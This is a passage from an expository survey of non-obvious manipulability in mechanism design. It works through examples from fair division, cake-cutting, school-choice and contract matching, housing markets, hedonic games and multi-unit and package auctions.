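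Requiring consistency narrows the larger family back to one rule. Consistency means that if some people leave with their shares and the rule divides the rest among those who stay, nobody's share changes. The proportional simple rule is not consistent in our example. After person 1 leaves with 2, the other two divide 10 units, so equal division rises from 4 to 5. Both want more than 5, so every simple rule now gives them 5 each instead of the 4.5 and 5.5 they had before.

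Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2024), in *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule*, prove without assuming own-peak-onliness that the uniform rule is the only efficient, consistent and NOM rule that satisfies the equal division guarantee. To show that a person with a low peak cannot get less than her peak, they add many people with slightly lower peaks to the problem, until equal division lies between her supposed share and her peak. Consistency keeps her share the same in the larger problem, so she prefers equal division whatever the rest of her preference looks like. A designer who insists on consistency therefore gains no new rules by weakening strategy-proofness to NOM.

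### Why the domain barely grows

NOM allows many more rules than strategy-proofness does, but Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that it does not allow many more preferences. A preference is single-plateaued if it has an interval of equally good ideal amounts and gets strictly worse on both sides of that interval. The single-plateaued preferences are a maximal domain for the four properties in the theorem above, so if we add any other continuous preference, no rule satisfies all four. Ching and Serizawa found the same maximal domain in 1998 for efficiency, symmetry and strategy-proofness.

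An example with two people and 8 units shows why. Person 1 has a peak of 6 but is indifferent between 3 and 4, which a single-plateaued preference does not allow. Person 2 has a single-peaked preference with a peak of 5. Either can secure 4 units by asking for 4, so person 2 must get at least 4, or she would have an obvious manipulation. The same holds for person 1, because an own-peak-only rule treats her like someone with a single-peaked preference and a peak of 6. Since there are only 8 units, each must get exactly 4. But giving 3 units to person 1 and 5 to person 2 would be better for person 2 and just as good for person 1, so the rule is not efficient.

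The argument works with NOM in place of strategy-proofness because the only lie it uses is to ask for equal division, which has a single certain outcome. If someone gains from that lie, the manipulation is obvious, so NOM rules it out.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio's result is slightly weaker than Ching and Serizawa's in one respect, because it leaves open whether other maximal domains exist for its properties, while Ching and Serizawa's domain is the only maximal one for theirs. Both results require the rule to work for every amount $\Omega$. In the example, we chose 8 units so that equal division fell at the end of the flat stretch. Massó and Neme (2001), in *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, studied strategy-proof rules for a single fixed amount, and Thomson describes the domain they found as significantly broader.

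### Preferences with valleys

Some realistic preferences are far from single-peaked. In a December 2025 paper, Arribillaga and Bonifacio give the example of farmers sharing irrigation water. Each farmer has an ideal amount but loses a subsidy if her allocation falls within a certain band, so she prefers amounts on either side of the band to amounts inside it. The paper assumes only that each person has a unique ideal amount.

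The uniform rule fails NOM on this domain. Suppose three farmers share 12 units, and one of them has a peak of 10 but would lose her subsidy if she received between 5 and 8. If she is truthful and the others ask for 3 each, she gets 6 and loses the subsidy. If she asks for 4, she is certain to get 4, which she prefers to 6.

Efficient rules run into several impossibilities here:

- No efficient and strategy-proof rule ensures that everyone finds her share at least as good as equal division.
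- No efficient, own-peak-only and NOM rule satisfies the equal division guarantee.
- With two people, every efficient, own-peak-only and NOM rule is dictatorial, so one of them always gets her peak.
- With more than two, every efficient and own-peak-only rule is bossy, meaning that someone can change another person's share without changing her own.

To prove the two-person result, suppose that an efficient, own-peak-only rule gives neither person her peak at some profile. The rule would choose the same division if person 2 had a different preference with the same peak. Under one such preference, person 2 would rather have what remains after person 1 takes her peak than her current share. Giving person 1 her peak would then make both better off, which contradicts efficiency. So at least one person gets her peak at every profile, and NOM ensures that it is always the same person.

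Own-peak-onliness causes much of the trouble. Suppose preferences are continuous, and a rule uses them in full to choose an efficient division that nobody finds worse than equal division. One can always find such a division, for example by representing preferences with continuous utilities and maximising their sum over all divisions that nobody finds worse than equal division. A truthful person then never gets a share she finds worse than $\Omega/n$. If she lies and everyone else has a peak of $\Omega/n$, the others must all get $\Omega/n$, so she gets it too. No lie therefore improves her worst case, and efficiency ensures, as before, that no lie improves her best case. The rule satisfies NOM, although no strategy-proof rule could have its other two properties. However, it requires people to report a whole preference instead of a single number.

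Arribillaga and Bonifacio instead keep own-peak-onliness and weaken efficiency to unanimity, which requires only that everyone gets her peak when the peaks add up to $\Omega$. The rules that satisfy unanimity, NOM, own-peak-onliness and the equal division guarantee are the ones they call agreeable. An agreeable rule picks a group whose peaks add up to the group's combined equal shares, gives the members their peaks, and gives everyone else an equal share. If the peaks of all $n$ people add up to $\Omega$, the rule must pick everyone.

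With 12 units and peaks of 2, 6 and 10, persons 1 and 2 together want 8 units, which is exactly two equal shares. An agreeable rule may therefore choose $(2, 6, 4)$. Another agreeable rule, the egalitarian status quo rule, chooses $(4, 4, 4)$ because it departs from equal division only when all the peaks add up to $\Omega$.

A person who tells the truth and whose peak is at most $\Omega$ can get only her peak or equal division. Equal division also remains possible whenever she lies, so these rules satisfy NOM for the same reason simple rules do.

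The family is large, but in practice its rules rarely choose different divisions. If person 2's peak were 6.01 instead of 6, every agreeable rule would choose $(4, 4, 4)$. Unless people report round numbers, a group's peaks will almost never add up to exactly its combined equal shares, so these rules amount to equal division with a few exceptions.

### Cutting a cake

In cake-cutting, people value the parts of the good differently, and fairness usually requires that each of $n$ people get a piece worth at least $1/n$ of the whole cake to her. No strategy-proof procedure can guarantee this if it is deterministic and only asks people to mark pieces of a given value or to evaluate pieces. Brânzei and Miltersen proved in 2015, as Ortega and Segal-Halevi recount, that such a strategy-proof procedure is dictatorial when there are two people and gives someone no cake when there are three or more.

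NOM avoids this conflict. Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove that the "leftmost leaves" procedure guarantees everyone a fair share and is not obviously manipulable for any number of people. First, all $n$ people simultaneously mark the cake, each at the point where the part to the left is worth $1/n$ of the cake to her. Whoever marks furthest left takes the piece up to her mark and leaves. The others then mark the rest of the cake, each at the point where the next piece is worth $1/(n-1)$ of the remainder to her, and so on until one person is left with the last piece.

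Suppose three people share a cake 12 centimetres long, and Ana values every centimetre equally. She marks at 4, while the others mark at 3 and 5. The person who marked at 3 leaves with the first 3 centimetres. Ana now wants half of the remaining 9, so she marks at 7.5. The other person marks at 9, so Ana takes the piece from 3 to 7.5, which is worth 37.5% of the cake to her.

A truthful person gets at least $1/n$. If someone else leaves first, the piece that person takes is worth at most $1/n$ to her, so at least $(n-1)/n$ remains for $n-1$ people. No lie can guarantee her more, because the others might all share her valuation and report it truthfully. Each of them would then get a piece worth at least $1/n$ by that valuation, which leaves at most $1/n$ for her. The same argument applies to the remaining cake in each later round. As with two people, no lie improves the best case, because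 a truthful person may end up with almost the whole cake.

Whether the procedure is obviously manipulable can depend on exactly what people are asked to mark. In a common variant, they mark a piece worth $1/n$ of the original cake in every round. Suppose there are five people, and one of them values the cake evenly. If someone else leaves with the first tenth, she could secure a quarter of the remaining 0.9, or 0.225, but she is asked to mark a piece worth only 0.2. She improves her worst case by marking further right, so the variant is obviously manipulable.

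Last diminisher, another classic procedure, also fails. With two people, the first marks a piece worth half the cake to her. The second may then trim it to a piece worth half the cake to him and take it. If the marked piece is worth much more than half to him, he does better by trimming only a sliver. He has seen the first mark, so he can be certain of the gain.

NOM is easier to satisfy when people report their whole valuation at once. Ortega and Segal-Halevi show that every such mechanism satisfies NOM if it is efficient and always gives each person at least $1/n$ of the total value, by her reported valuation. One example is the mechanism that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. It is also envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's share, but it may give someone several separate pieces. Their paper leaves open whether a NOM mechanism can be envy-free and give everyone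 a single connected piece.

*On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) proposes other weakenings of strategy-proofness for risk-averse people and finds that they neither imply NOM nor follow from it. A mechanism in the paper satisfies one of these conditions but is obviously manipulable.

A laboratory experiment by Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi is more directly relevant to NOM than the school-choice experiments because it compares manipulable procedures with and without obvious manipulations. Participants were truthful in 44% of cases under procedures that satisfy NOM and in 31% under procedures that do not. They manipulated less often under leftmost leaves than under last diminisher, by 29 percentage points with two opponents and 16 with three. But last diminisher also shows people earlier cuts before they answer, so better information may explain some of the difference.

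In the Selfridge–Conway procedure for three people, the first person is supposed to cut the cake into three pieces of equal value to her, and she can then never end up with all three. If she instead cuts one piece that contains almost all the value, she might keep nearly everything, so the procedure is obviously manipulable. But participants were about as truthful under it as under the procedures that satisfy NOM, and Ortega and Segal-Halevi have no explanation for this.

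## School places, houses and indivisible goods

A school place or a house must go to one person, unlike water or cake, which people can divide in any proportion. Assigning such indivisible goods was among the first problems to which Troyan and Morrill applied their definition. Neither the Boston mechanism nor a version of deferred acceptance in which schools make the offers is strategy-proof, but families can find a profitable lie much more easily under the Boston mechanism.

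### The Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance

In both mechanisms, each student ranks the schools. Each school has a fixed number of places and a priority order over students, which may depend on where a student lives or whether a sibling already attends.

Under the Boston mechanism, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first and admits them in order of priority until it is full. These admissions are final. Schools with places left then consider the rejected students who ranked them second, and so on.

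Deferred acceptance also starts with first choices, but schools accept students only provisionally. A rejected student applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the students it has already accepted, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

Suppose three students compete for schools $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have one place each. Student 1 prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. She has the lowest priority at $a$ and the highest at $b$.

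| First choices of the other two | Boston, truth | Boston, she ranks $b$ first | Deferred acceptance, truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither is $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ or $b$ |
| one is $a$, the other is $b$ | $c$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| at least one is $a$, neither is $b$ | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |

In the second row, she gets $c$ under the Boston mechanism if she is truthful, because $b$ has given its place to a student with lower priority by the time $a$ rejects her. If she ranks $b$ first, she is certain to get it. This lie is an obvious manipulation because it improves her worst case from $c$ to $b$, even though in the first row it gets her $b$ instead of $a$. Under deferred acceptance, her priority at $b$ still counts if she applies there late, so she can safely try for $a$ first.

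Families do misreport under the Boston mechanism, and Troyan cites a 2018 study by Umut Dur, Robert Hammond and Thayer Morrill as evidence. According to a 2018 blog post about the study, *uneven playing fields in school choice*, the study covers Wake County, North Carolina, one of the largest school districts in the United States, and offers the first direct measure of which students rank schools in their true order of preference. Troyan also notes that parent groups that share information about school assignment are quite common.

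But not every family finds the manipulation. In 2005, Boston's school committee voted to replace its mechanism with deferred acceptance. Thomas Payzant, then the city's school superintendent, argued that a strategy-proof algorithm would reduce the harm to "parents who do not strategize or do not strategize well".

### Stable matchings

A matching is stable if no student would rather have no place than the one she has, and no student prefers a school that has an empty place or has admitted someone with lower priority than hers. The Boston outcome in the second row of the table is unstable, because student 1 prefers $b$ to $c$ and has the highest priority at $b$. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching, and every student likes it at least as much as any other stable matching.

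If schools make the offers instead, the outcome is the stable matching that students like least. Each school offers its places to the students with the highest priority, who hold their best offer and reject the others. Schools then offer the rejected places to the students next in priority.

This version is manipulable. Suppose there are two students and two schools with one place each. Student 1 prefers $a$ to $b$, but she has priority at $b$ and student 2 has priority at $a$. School $b$ makes its first offer to student 1, and school $a$ makes its first offer to student 2. If both accept, student 1 gets $b$.

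Student 1 could instead report that she would rather have no place than go to $b$. School $b$ would then make an offer to student 2. If student 2 prefers $b$, she gives up her place at $a$, which goes to student 1. But if student 2 prefers $a$, student 1 ends up with no place. Student 1's best case is still $a$, but her worst case falls from $b$ to no place, so the lie is not an obvious manipulation.

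Troyan and Morrill proved that every stable-dominating mechanism satisfies NOM. They call a mechanism stable-dominating if no student gets an unacceptable place and the outcome is either a stable matching or one that every student likes at least as much as some stable matching.

Both versions of deferred acceptance belong to this class, as does efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. In ordinary deferred acceptance, a student may hold a place temporarily, causing the school to reject someone else, and then lose it anyway. The efficiency-adjusted version removes that school from her list and runs the process again, which may help others without hurting her.

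To see why all these mechanisms pass, suppose the worst outcome a truthful student can get is school $w$. She likes $w$ at least as much as her outcome in some stable matching, where every school she prefers to $w$ is full of students with higher priority. Now let each of those students report that only the school she holds in that matching is acceptable, and let everyone else report that no school is.

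Whatever our student reports, those students keep their places in any stable matching, because she is the only other person who might want one of those places and she has lower priority. They also keep them in any improvement on a stable matching, since each already has the only school they accept. Our student therefore can't get anything better than $w$ against these reports, so no lie improves her worst case. Lying can't improve her best case either, because she gets her favourite school by telling the truth if nobody else wants a place.

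Arribillaga and Risma (2023), in *Obvious Manipulations in Matching without and with Contracts*, explain that Troyan and Morrill's proof used Hall's 1935 theorem, which gives the condition for having enough different students to fill all the preferred schools at once.

### Matches with different terms

Arribillaga and Risma study matches that also have terms, such as a salary or a schedule. In their model, doctors apply to hospitals. A contract names a doctor, a hospital and the terms, so the same doctor and hospital may have several possible contracts. Hospitals' preferences must be substitutable, meaning a hospital never drops a contract because other offers have disappeared. Hospitals need not rank doctors by a fixed priority.

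The following table shows which mechanisms satisfy NOM for doctors.

| Mechanism | One possible contract per pair | Several possible contracts per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-proposing deferred acceptance | yes | yes |
| Hospital-proposing deferred acceptance | yes | no |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | yes | no |
| Median stable mechanism | yes | no |

Suppose a hospital would hire a doctor at either a low or a high salary and prefers her at either salary to anyone else. Under hospital-proposing deferred acceptance, the hospital offers her the low salary first. If she reports that this is acceptable, she never receives the high offer. If she reports that it is unacceptable, she gets the high salary, whatever the other doctors do.

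The proof for school places fails here because the hospital rejects the high-salary contract for another contract with the same doctor, so no rival fills the post. The doctor's lie improves both her worst case and her best case. This example contradicts Arribillaga and Risma's claim that stable-dominating mechanisms never allow best-case obvious manipulations. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* confirms that hospital-proposing deferred acceptance can allow both worst-case and best-case obvious manipulations.

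Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance fails for a different reason. Suppose a hospital with one post would most like to hire doctor 1 full-time, then doctor 2, then doctor 1 part-time. Doctor 1 would accept only part-time work. If she says so and doctor 2 applies, doctor 2 gets the post.

If doctor 1 instead reports full-time work as an acceptable second choice, ordinary deferred acceptance hires her full-time and leaves doctor 2 without a post. The adjustment then gives doctor 1 the part-time contract, because she ranks it higher and the change cannot make doctor 2 worse off. Lying therefore guarantees her the contract she wants, when she might get nothing by telling the truth. The same lie works under any efficient mechanism that improves on doctor-proposing deferred acceptance.

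Arribillaga and Risma call both lies "very obvious" because neither ever hurts the doctor and each sometimes helps her. They say every such lie is an obvious manipulation. This is not true in general, but in both of their examples the lie improves the doctor's worst case.

Doctor-proposing deferred acceptance is not obviously manipulable, even though substitutable preferences alone do not make it strategy-proof. A truthful doctor offers her contracts one at a time, starting with her favourite. In her worst case, a hospital eventually rejects the last contract that she prefers to her final outcome. No hospital is holding an offer from her at that point, so the hospitals rejected each contract she has offered in favour of contracts with other doctors. If those doctors reported that only the contracts the hospitals were then holding were acceptable, the hospitals would refuse every contract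 she prefers to her final outcome, whatever she reported.

The median stable mechanism is a possible compromise between the two sides. It orders each doctor's stable outcomes from best to worst and gives every doctor the one in the middle of her list, which again produces a stable matching. A mechanism can also use any other fixed position between best and worst.

Arribillaga and Risma (2025), in *A Note on Obvious Manipulations of Quantile Stable Mechanisms*, proved that every quantile stable mechanism is obviously manipulable except doctor-proposing deferred acceptance. Suppose a doctor and a hospital could agree on any of five salaries, and nobody else wants to deal with either of them. If both report truthfully, the median mechanism chooses the third highest salary. If the doctor instead reports that only the highest is acceptable, that salary becomes the only stable outcome, so she gets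 it.

Even doctor-proposing deferred acceptance can violate NOM if doctors may hold several posts. Suppose a doctor would like both a surgical and a medical placement at the same hospital, but prefers the medical one if she can have only one. The hospital prefers her to anyone else for either placement, but it will give her only one and would rather give her the surgical one. If she truthfully offers to do both, it chooses surgery. If she reports that only the medical placement is acceptable, she gets that one. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* shows that the mechanism satisfies NOM if no doctor ever wants two contracts with the same hospital.

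### Minimising the average rank

Deferred acceptance puts priorities ahead of how well people do on average. A rank-minimising mechanism instead chooses an assignment with the lowest average rank, where each person's favourite object has rank 1, her second choice rank 2, and so on. Nikzad notes that Teach For America, which places college graduates in low-performing schools, explicitly uses the distribution of ranks to choose its assignments.

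Such a mechanism rewards people for exaggerating how much they dislike their second choice. Suppose three people each receive one of three objects.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Person 2 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Person 3 | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |

Person 3 gets $c$. The ranks add up to 4 whether person 1 or person 2 gets $a$, so a lottery breaks the tie. If person 1 reports $a, c, b$ instead, giving her $b$ would raise the total to 5, so the mechanism gives her $a$ for certain.

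To apply the test to a mechanism with lotteries, Troyan looks at every object a person might receive, for any reports by the others and any result of the lottery. The person's worst case is the worst of these objects and the best case is the best, regardless of their probabilities. In the example, the lie is not an obvious manipulation. It guarantees $a$ against these particular reports, but the person could still receive $c$ if the others reported differently, and could also receive $a$ by telling the truth.

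According to the revised abstract of Troyan's paper, every rank-minimising mechanism with full support satisfies NOM. A mechanism has full support if its lottery gives every rank-minimising assignment some chance, for example by making them all equally likely.

The proof also covers objects with several places, such as schools. Let $w$ be the first school in a person's true ranking at which the total number of places so far is enough for everybody. If she is truthful, she never gets anything worse than $w$. If she did, $w$ or a school she likes better would have an empty place, and moving her there would lower the average rank.

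Now suppose she submits a false ranking and everyone else submits the same one. Any assignment that fills the places in the order of that ranking minimises the average, so she might get any school the assignment uses. Together those schools have room for everybody, but the schools she prefers to $w$ do not, so she might get $w$ or something worse. The lie therefore cannot improve her worst case. If she is truthful, her best case is her favourite school, because she might win the lottery for it when everyone submits the same ranking.

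Without full support, the result depends on how the mechanism chooses among tied assignments. Suppose there are again three people and three objects, and the mechanism breaks ties against person 1 when she ranks $a$ first but in her favour when she ranks $b$ first. If everyone truthfully reports $a, b, c$, she gets $c$. If she reports $b, a, c$ instead, she never gets $c$, whatever the others report. Swapping $c$ for $b$ would lower her rank by 2 and raise the other person's by at most 2, so some rank-minimising assignment always gives her something better than $c$, and the tie-break picks one. Her misreport is therefore an obvious manipulation under this tie-break.

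Truthfulness also becomes less attractive if people can refuse what they get and take an outside option. Someone can rank the outside option last, below objects she would never accept, which makes denying her the objects she likes count as a worse outcome. If she then receives something unacceptable, she can refuse it, and the object may go to waste even though another person wanted it.

### Housing markets

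In a housing market, each person owns one house and may exchange it for another without payment. The standard mechanism, top trading cycles, is strategy-proof. Everyone points to the owner of her favourite house. At least one cycle always forms, possibly a single person who points to herself. Each person in a cycle takes the house of the person she points to and leaves, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining houses.

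Doi and colleagues consider a much larger class of mechanisms. A mechanism is individually rational if nobody gets a house she likes less than her own, and pair-efficient if no two people would both gain by swapping the houses they receive. Pair efficiency is weaker than efficiency, because three people might all gain from a three-way exchange even when no two of them would both gain from a swap.

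Every individually rational and pair-efficient mechanism satisfies non-obvious manipulability (NOM) if, for each house, the domain contains a preference that ranks it first. This is also true if, for each house, the domain contains a preference that ranks it last.

A truthful person never gets anything worse than her own house. If she lies, she still keeps her own house when everyone else ranks their own house first, because they all keep theirs. No lie therefore improves her worst case.

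In the best case, she gets her favourite house by telling the truth. If she already owns it, individual rationality guarantees that she keeps it. If someone else owns it, suppose that owner ranks her house first and everyone else ranks their own house first. Everyone else then keeps their house, and the two of them must swap, since otherwise both would gain by swapping.

If the domain only guarantees that each house can be ranked last, one can use such rankings instead. When all the others rank her house last, none of them will take it, so she keeps it whatever she reports. When they all rank her favourite house last, only she or its owner could end up with it. If the owner kept it, both would gain by swapping.

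The universal domain meets both conditions. If the houses stand along a road, single-peaked preferences meet the first condition and single-dipped preferences meet the second. Under single-dipped preferences, houses get better with distance from a worst point, such as a noisy factory. Demoor and others independently proved a similar result for the universal domain.

Many very different mechanisms pass as a result. One of them chooses the assignment with the lowest average rank among those that give nobody a house worse than her own. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 own houses 1, 2 and 3 respectively and have the following preferences.

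| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | house 2 | house 1 | house 3 |
| Person 2 | house 1 | house 3 | house 2 |
| Person 3 | house 1 | house 2 | house 3 |

This mechanism gives house 2 to person 1, house 3 to person 2 and house 1 to person 3, for a total rank of 4. Person 2 can do better by ranking her own house second. The mechanism can then no longer give her house 3, and the best remaining assignment is a swap between persons 1 and 2, which gives her house 1, her favourite.

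Top trading cycles would have made the same swap without anyone lying. But both mechanisms satisfy NOM, because individual rationality and pair efficiency already determine the worst and best outcomes a truthful person can get. Doi and colleagues conclude that NOM does little to distinguish among reasonable mechanisms in this setting. A version of NOM for coalitions does single out top trading cycles.

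### Sharing out indivisible goods

When people divide several items, such as a dead relative's furniture, each may receive more than one. If a person's value for a set of items is the sum of her values for the individual items, and nobody pays anything, then every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

Strategy-proofness also conflicts with fairness. Envy is sometimes unavoidable, since there may be only one valuable item. A weaker requirement, envy-freeness up to one item, allows a person to envy another's set only if removing some one item from it would end the envy. No deterministic strategy-proof rule that gives out all the items can guarantee this, even for two people.

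Psomas and Verma showed in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) that NOM avoids both problems. A rule can satisfy NOM and be efficient without having a dictator, and a rule can satisfy NOM and guarantee envy-freeness up to one item. They also found a way to convert any algorithm with this fairness guarantee into a mechanism that keeps the guarantee and satisfies NOM. The conversion uses the algorithm as a component and does not depend on how it works inside.

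Some fair algorithms, such as round-robin, need no conversion. In round-robin, people take turns receiving the remaining item that is highest in their reported ranking. With two people, the one who goes first has no reason to envy the other, because she prefers each of her items to the one the other person takes next. The second person has no reason to envy the first if we leave out the first item taken.

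Round-robin is manipulable. Suppose person 1 goes first and ranks the items $a, b, c, d$, while person 2 ranks them $b, c, d, a$. If person 1 is truthful, she gets $a$ and $c$. If she ranks $b$ first, she gets $b$ and then $a$ on her next turn. But if person 2 shared her true ranking, he would take $a$ on his first turn, and she would end up with $b$ and $c$.

The same idea shows that no lie improves her worst case. If she is truthful, at most $2(k-1)$ items have been taken before her $k$-th turn, so the item she takes then is at least as good as number $2k-1$ in her ranking. Suppose instead that she lies and person 2 reports the same ranking as her true one. She took the last of her $k$ best items on her $k$-th turn or later. By then person 2 had taken at least $k-1$ items, all of which she likes better than that one. Her $k$-th best item therefore ranks below at least $k-1$ of person 2's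 items and $k-1$ of her own, so it is no better than number $2k-1$. A lie can't improve her best case either, because the truth already gets her the items at the top of her ranking if person 2 wants only the others.

One efficient rule gives each item to the person who reports the highest value for it, which maximises the sum of reported values. If people may report any non-negative numbers, this rule trivially satisfies NOM. Whatever a person reports, her worst case is that the others outbid her on everything. If she is truthful, her best case is that nobody else wants anything and she gets everything she values.

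Yet the rule is very easy to exploit. If an agent multiplies all her values by a million, she keeps every item she would have won and may win many more. Comparing option sets does not detect this manipulation, because she might get everything or nothing with either report, truthful or inflated.

Limiting the total that people can report discourages exaggeration, but the rule may then fail NOM. Suppose two people each divide 100 points between items $a$ and $b$, and a fixed rule breaks ties. If both put all their points on $a$, one of them gets it, say person 1. She then gets $a$ whenever she puts all her points on it. Suppose her true values are 60 for $a$ and 40 for $b$. If she reports these values and person 2 reports 90 and 10, she gets only $b$. Putting all her points on $a$ is therefore an obvious manipulation.

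The same example shows that rules maximising the product of the two people's reported values, or the smaller of the two values, are also obviously manipulable. In cake-cutting, maximising the product is not obviously manipulable because everyone is sure of a fair share. With indivisible goods, no rule can guarantee both people half the total value when one item is worth more than half to each of them.

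### Forming groups

In a hedonic game, a designer divides people into groups, and each person cares only about who else is in her group. *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio, 2026) studies games in which people give each other scores, and a person's utility is either the sum of her scores for the members of her group or that sum divided by the size of the group. No strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest possible total utility. But if people may report any scores, every mechanism that maximises total utility satisfies NOM.

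The reason is much the same as for items when reported values have no limit. The others can bring about any division into groups, whatever one person reports, by reporting large enough positive and negative scores. Every report that person could make therefore has the same option set, so NOM again does not discourage exaggeration.

The conflict between welfare and NOM can return when people can report only a few scores. Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences*, consider people who classify everyone else as a friend or an enemy. If people care first about having many friends in their group and then about having few enemies, some mechanism maximises total utility and satisfies NOM, but no such mechanism exists if avoiding enemies comes first.

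Computing the best division is also hard, so Flammini and colleagues designed a faster NOM mechanism for people who put friends first. It guarantees at least about a quarter of the maximum total utility, whereas the guarantee of the best known deterministic strategy-proof mechanism worsens in proportion to the number of people.

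## Auctions and trade with payments

In an auction, rivals can usually outbid a bidder whatever she reports, so a lie rarely improves her worst case. But it can improve her best case by lowering the price she pays when she wins. The best-case condition of NOM therefore matters much more here than for efficient division rules, which satisfy it automatically.

### Pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions

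Suppose an object is worth 10 to a bidder. She gains 10 minus the price if she wins and 0 if she loses. In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays her own bid. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the highest losing bid. The table shows her gain if she bids her true value of 10 and if she bids 5.

| Highest rival bid | Pay-as-bid, she bids 10 | Pay-as-bid, she bids 5 | Uniform price, she bids 10 | Uniform price, she bids 5 |
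|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the pay-as-bid auction, a bidder who values winning at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, but she can gain 5 by bidding 5. Underbidding is an obvious manipulation because it improves her best case. Her worst case is 0 either way, so comparing worst cases alone would not detect the manipulation. In the uniform-price auction, a truthful bidder's best case is to win and pay nothing, which no lie can improve.

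The uniform-price auction is strategy-proof with one object, because it is then a second-price auction, but it is manipulable with several units. Suppose a bidder values two identical units at 10 and 8, and her only rival bids 6 for one unit. If she bids truthfully, she wins both units at a price of 6 each and gains 6. If she bids for only one unit, there is no losing bid, so she gets that unit for nothing and gains 10. Weretka and coauthors (2014) call this demand reduction. It is not an obvious manipulation, because a truthful bidder may win both units for nothing and gain 18.

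Troyan and Morrill proved in general that, when a seller offers identical units, the pay-as-bid auction is obviously manipulable and the uniform-price auction is not. The uniform-price result depends on which bid sets the price. If winners paid the lowest winning bid instead, our bidder could gain at most 2 by bidding 10 and 8, but she could gain 16 by bidding 1 for each unit if nobody else wanted any.

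Strategy-proofness in the large, another weakening of strategy-proofness, classifies the two auctions in the same way. It requires, roughly, that reporting truthfully be close to optimal when there are many participants. According to the *Supplementary Appendix* to the paper on this condition, the uniform-price auction satisfies it and the pay-as-bid auction does not. In a large market, a single bidder hardly affects a uniform price, but she can save money in a pay-as-bid auction by lowering a winning bid.

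Sellers may still have good reason to use pay-as-bid auctions. Weretka and coauthors found that strategic bidding generally makes both pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions inefficient, and that either can be better for efficiency or revenue. Pycia and Woodward (2023), in *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions*, found that the optimally designed pay-as-bid auction raises at least as much revenue as the uniform-price auction. The bidders in these models shade their bids skilfully, whereas NOM concerns bidders who know very little about their rivals.

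### Packages, budgets and the chance of a free win

Some auctions sell several different objects, such as radio licences, and let people bid on packages. Three common requirements are efficiency, which here counts the seller's revenue as well as the bidders' welfare; individual rationality, which means that no truthful bidder ends up worse off than if she had stayed away; and no subsidy, which means that nobody receives money. Shinozaki (2023), in *Non-obvious manipulability and efficiency in package assignment problems with money*, proved that a rule with these three properties satisfies NOM if and only if, for every bidder $i$ with utility function $u_i$,

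$$\sup_{u_{-i}} u_i\big(f_i(u_i, u_{-i})\big) = u_i(\text{all objects}, 0).$$

A truthful bidder's best case must be as good as getting everything for free. The result requires that bidders can have very high or very low values.

A bidder's worst case is the same for every report. If the others report high enough values, an efficient rule gives her nothing, and individual rationality and no subsidy ensure that she pays nothing. For the best case, suppose she reports tiny values and the others report even smaller ones. An efficient rule then gives her everything, and she pays at most the tiny value she reported. She can therefore lie to get everything for a payment as close to zero as she likes, so NOM requires that she can also do this by telling the truth.

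Shinozaki uses this condition to find a rule for bidders whose value for an object depends on how much they have already paid, or who have a budget they cannot exceed. Without these complications, the Vickrey auction, in which each winner pays the loss her presence causes the other bidders, is strategy-proof and has the other three properties. With either complication, no rule has all four properties when at least two units are for sale, and with private budgets, no rule has all four even when only one unit is for sale.

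Shinozaki gives an example in which the Vickrey auction is inefficient. Bidder 1 would pay 5 for one unit and 6 for two, while bidder 2 would pay 2 for each. The auction gives each of them one unit, for which bidder 1 pays 2 and bidder 2 pays 1. Because bidder 1 paid only 2 for her first unit, she is now willing to pay 3 for the other one. Bidder 2 would sell it for 2, so both could gain from a trade.

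Shinozaki's solution is a modified pay-as-bid rule. It normally gives the objects to the bidders who report the highest total value, and winners pay what they reported, up to their budgets. But if one bidder's reported values are far enough above everyone else's, she gets all the objects for free. The rule satisfies NOM, efficiency, individual rationality and no subsidy.

With one object and $n$ bidders, "sufficiently far" means more than $n-1$ times the highest other report. Suppose three bidders value the object at 10, 6 and 3. If the first bidder reports truthfully, she wins and pays 10. If she reports 13, which is more than twice 6, she gets the object for free. If she reports a million, she pays nothing unless someone else reports at least half a million. Reporting a million is not an obvious manipulation, because she might have to pay that amount, but bidders who roughly know each other's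 values would have a strong reason to exaggerate. The rule guarantees efficiency only with respect to reported values.

### Fairness among bidders

Kurashita and Sakai add a fairness requirement to the sale of $m$ identical objects to $n$ people who each want one. A bundle is a payment together with either an object or no object. A mechanism is egalitarian-equivalent if, at every profile, there is a reference bundle that every person likes exactly as much as the bundle she gets.

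Suppose one object is for sale and three people value it at 10, 4 and 4. If the first person buys it for 4, the reference bundle can be the object at a price of 4. The first person has this bundle, and the other two are indifferent between it and getting nothing.

If the values are 10, 5 and 4, no single price makes both losers indifferent between buying the object and getting nothing. The reference bundle must then be no object and no payment, so an efficient mechanism has to charge the winner her full value of 10. But winners who pay what they report have a reason to understate their values. Kurashita and Sakai prove that an egalitarian-equivalent mechanism satisfying strategy-proofness, individual rationality and no subsidy can sell objects only when the valuations ranked $m+1$ and lower are all equal. If there are at least two more people than objects, no such mechanism is efficient.

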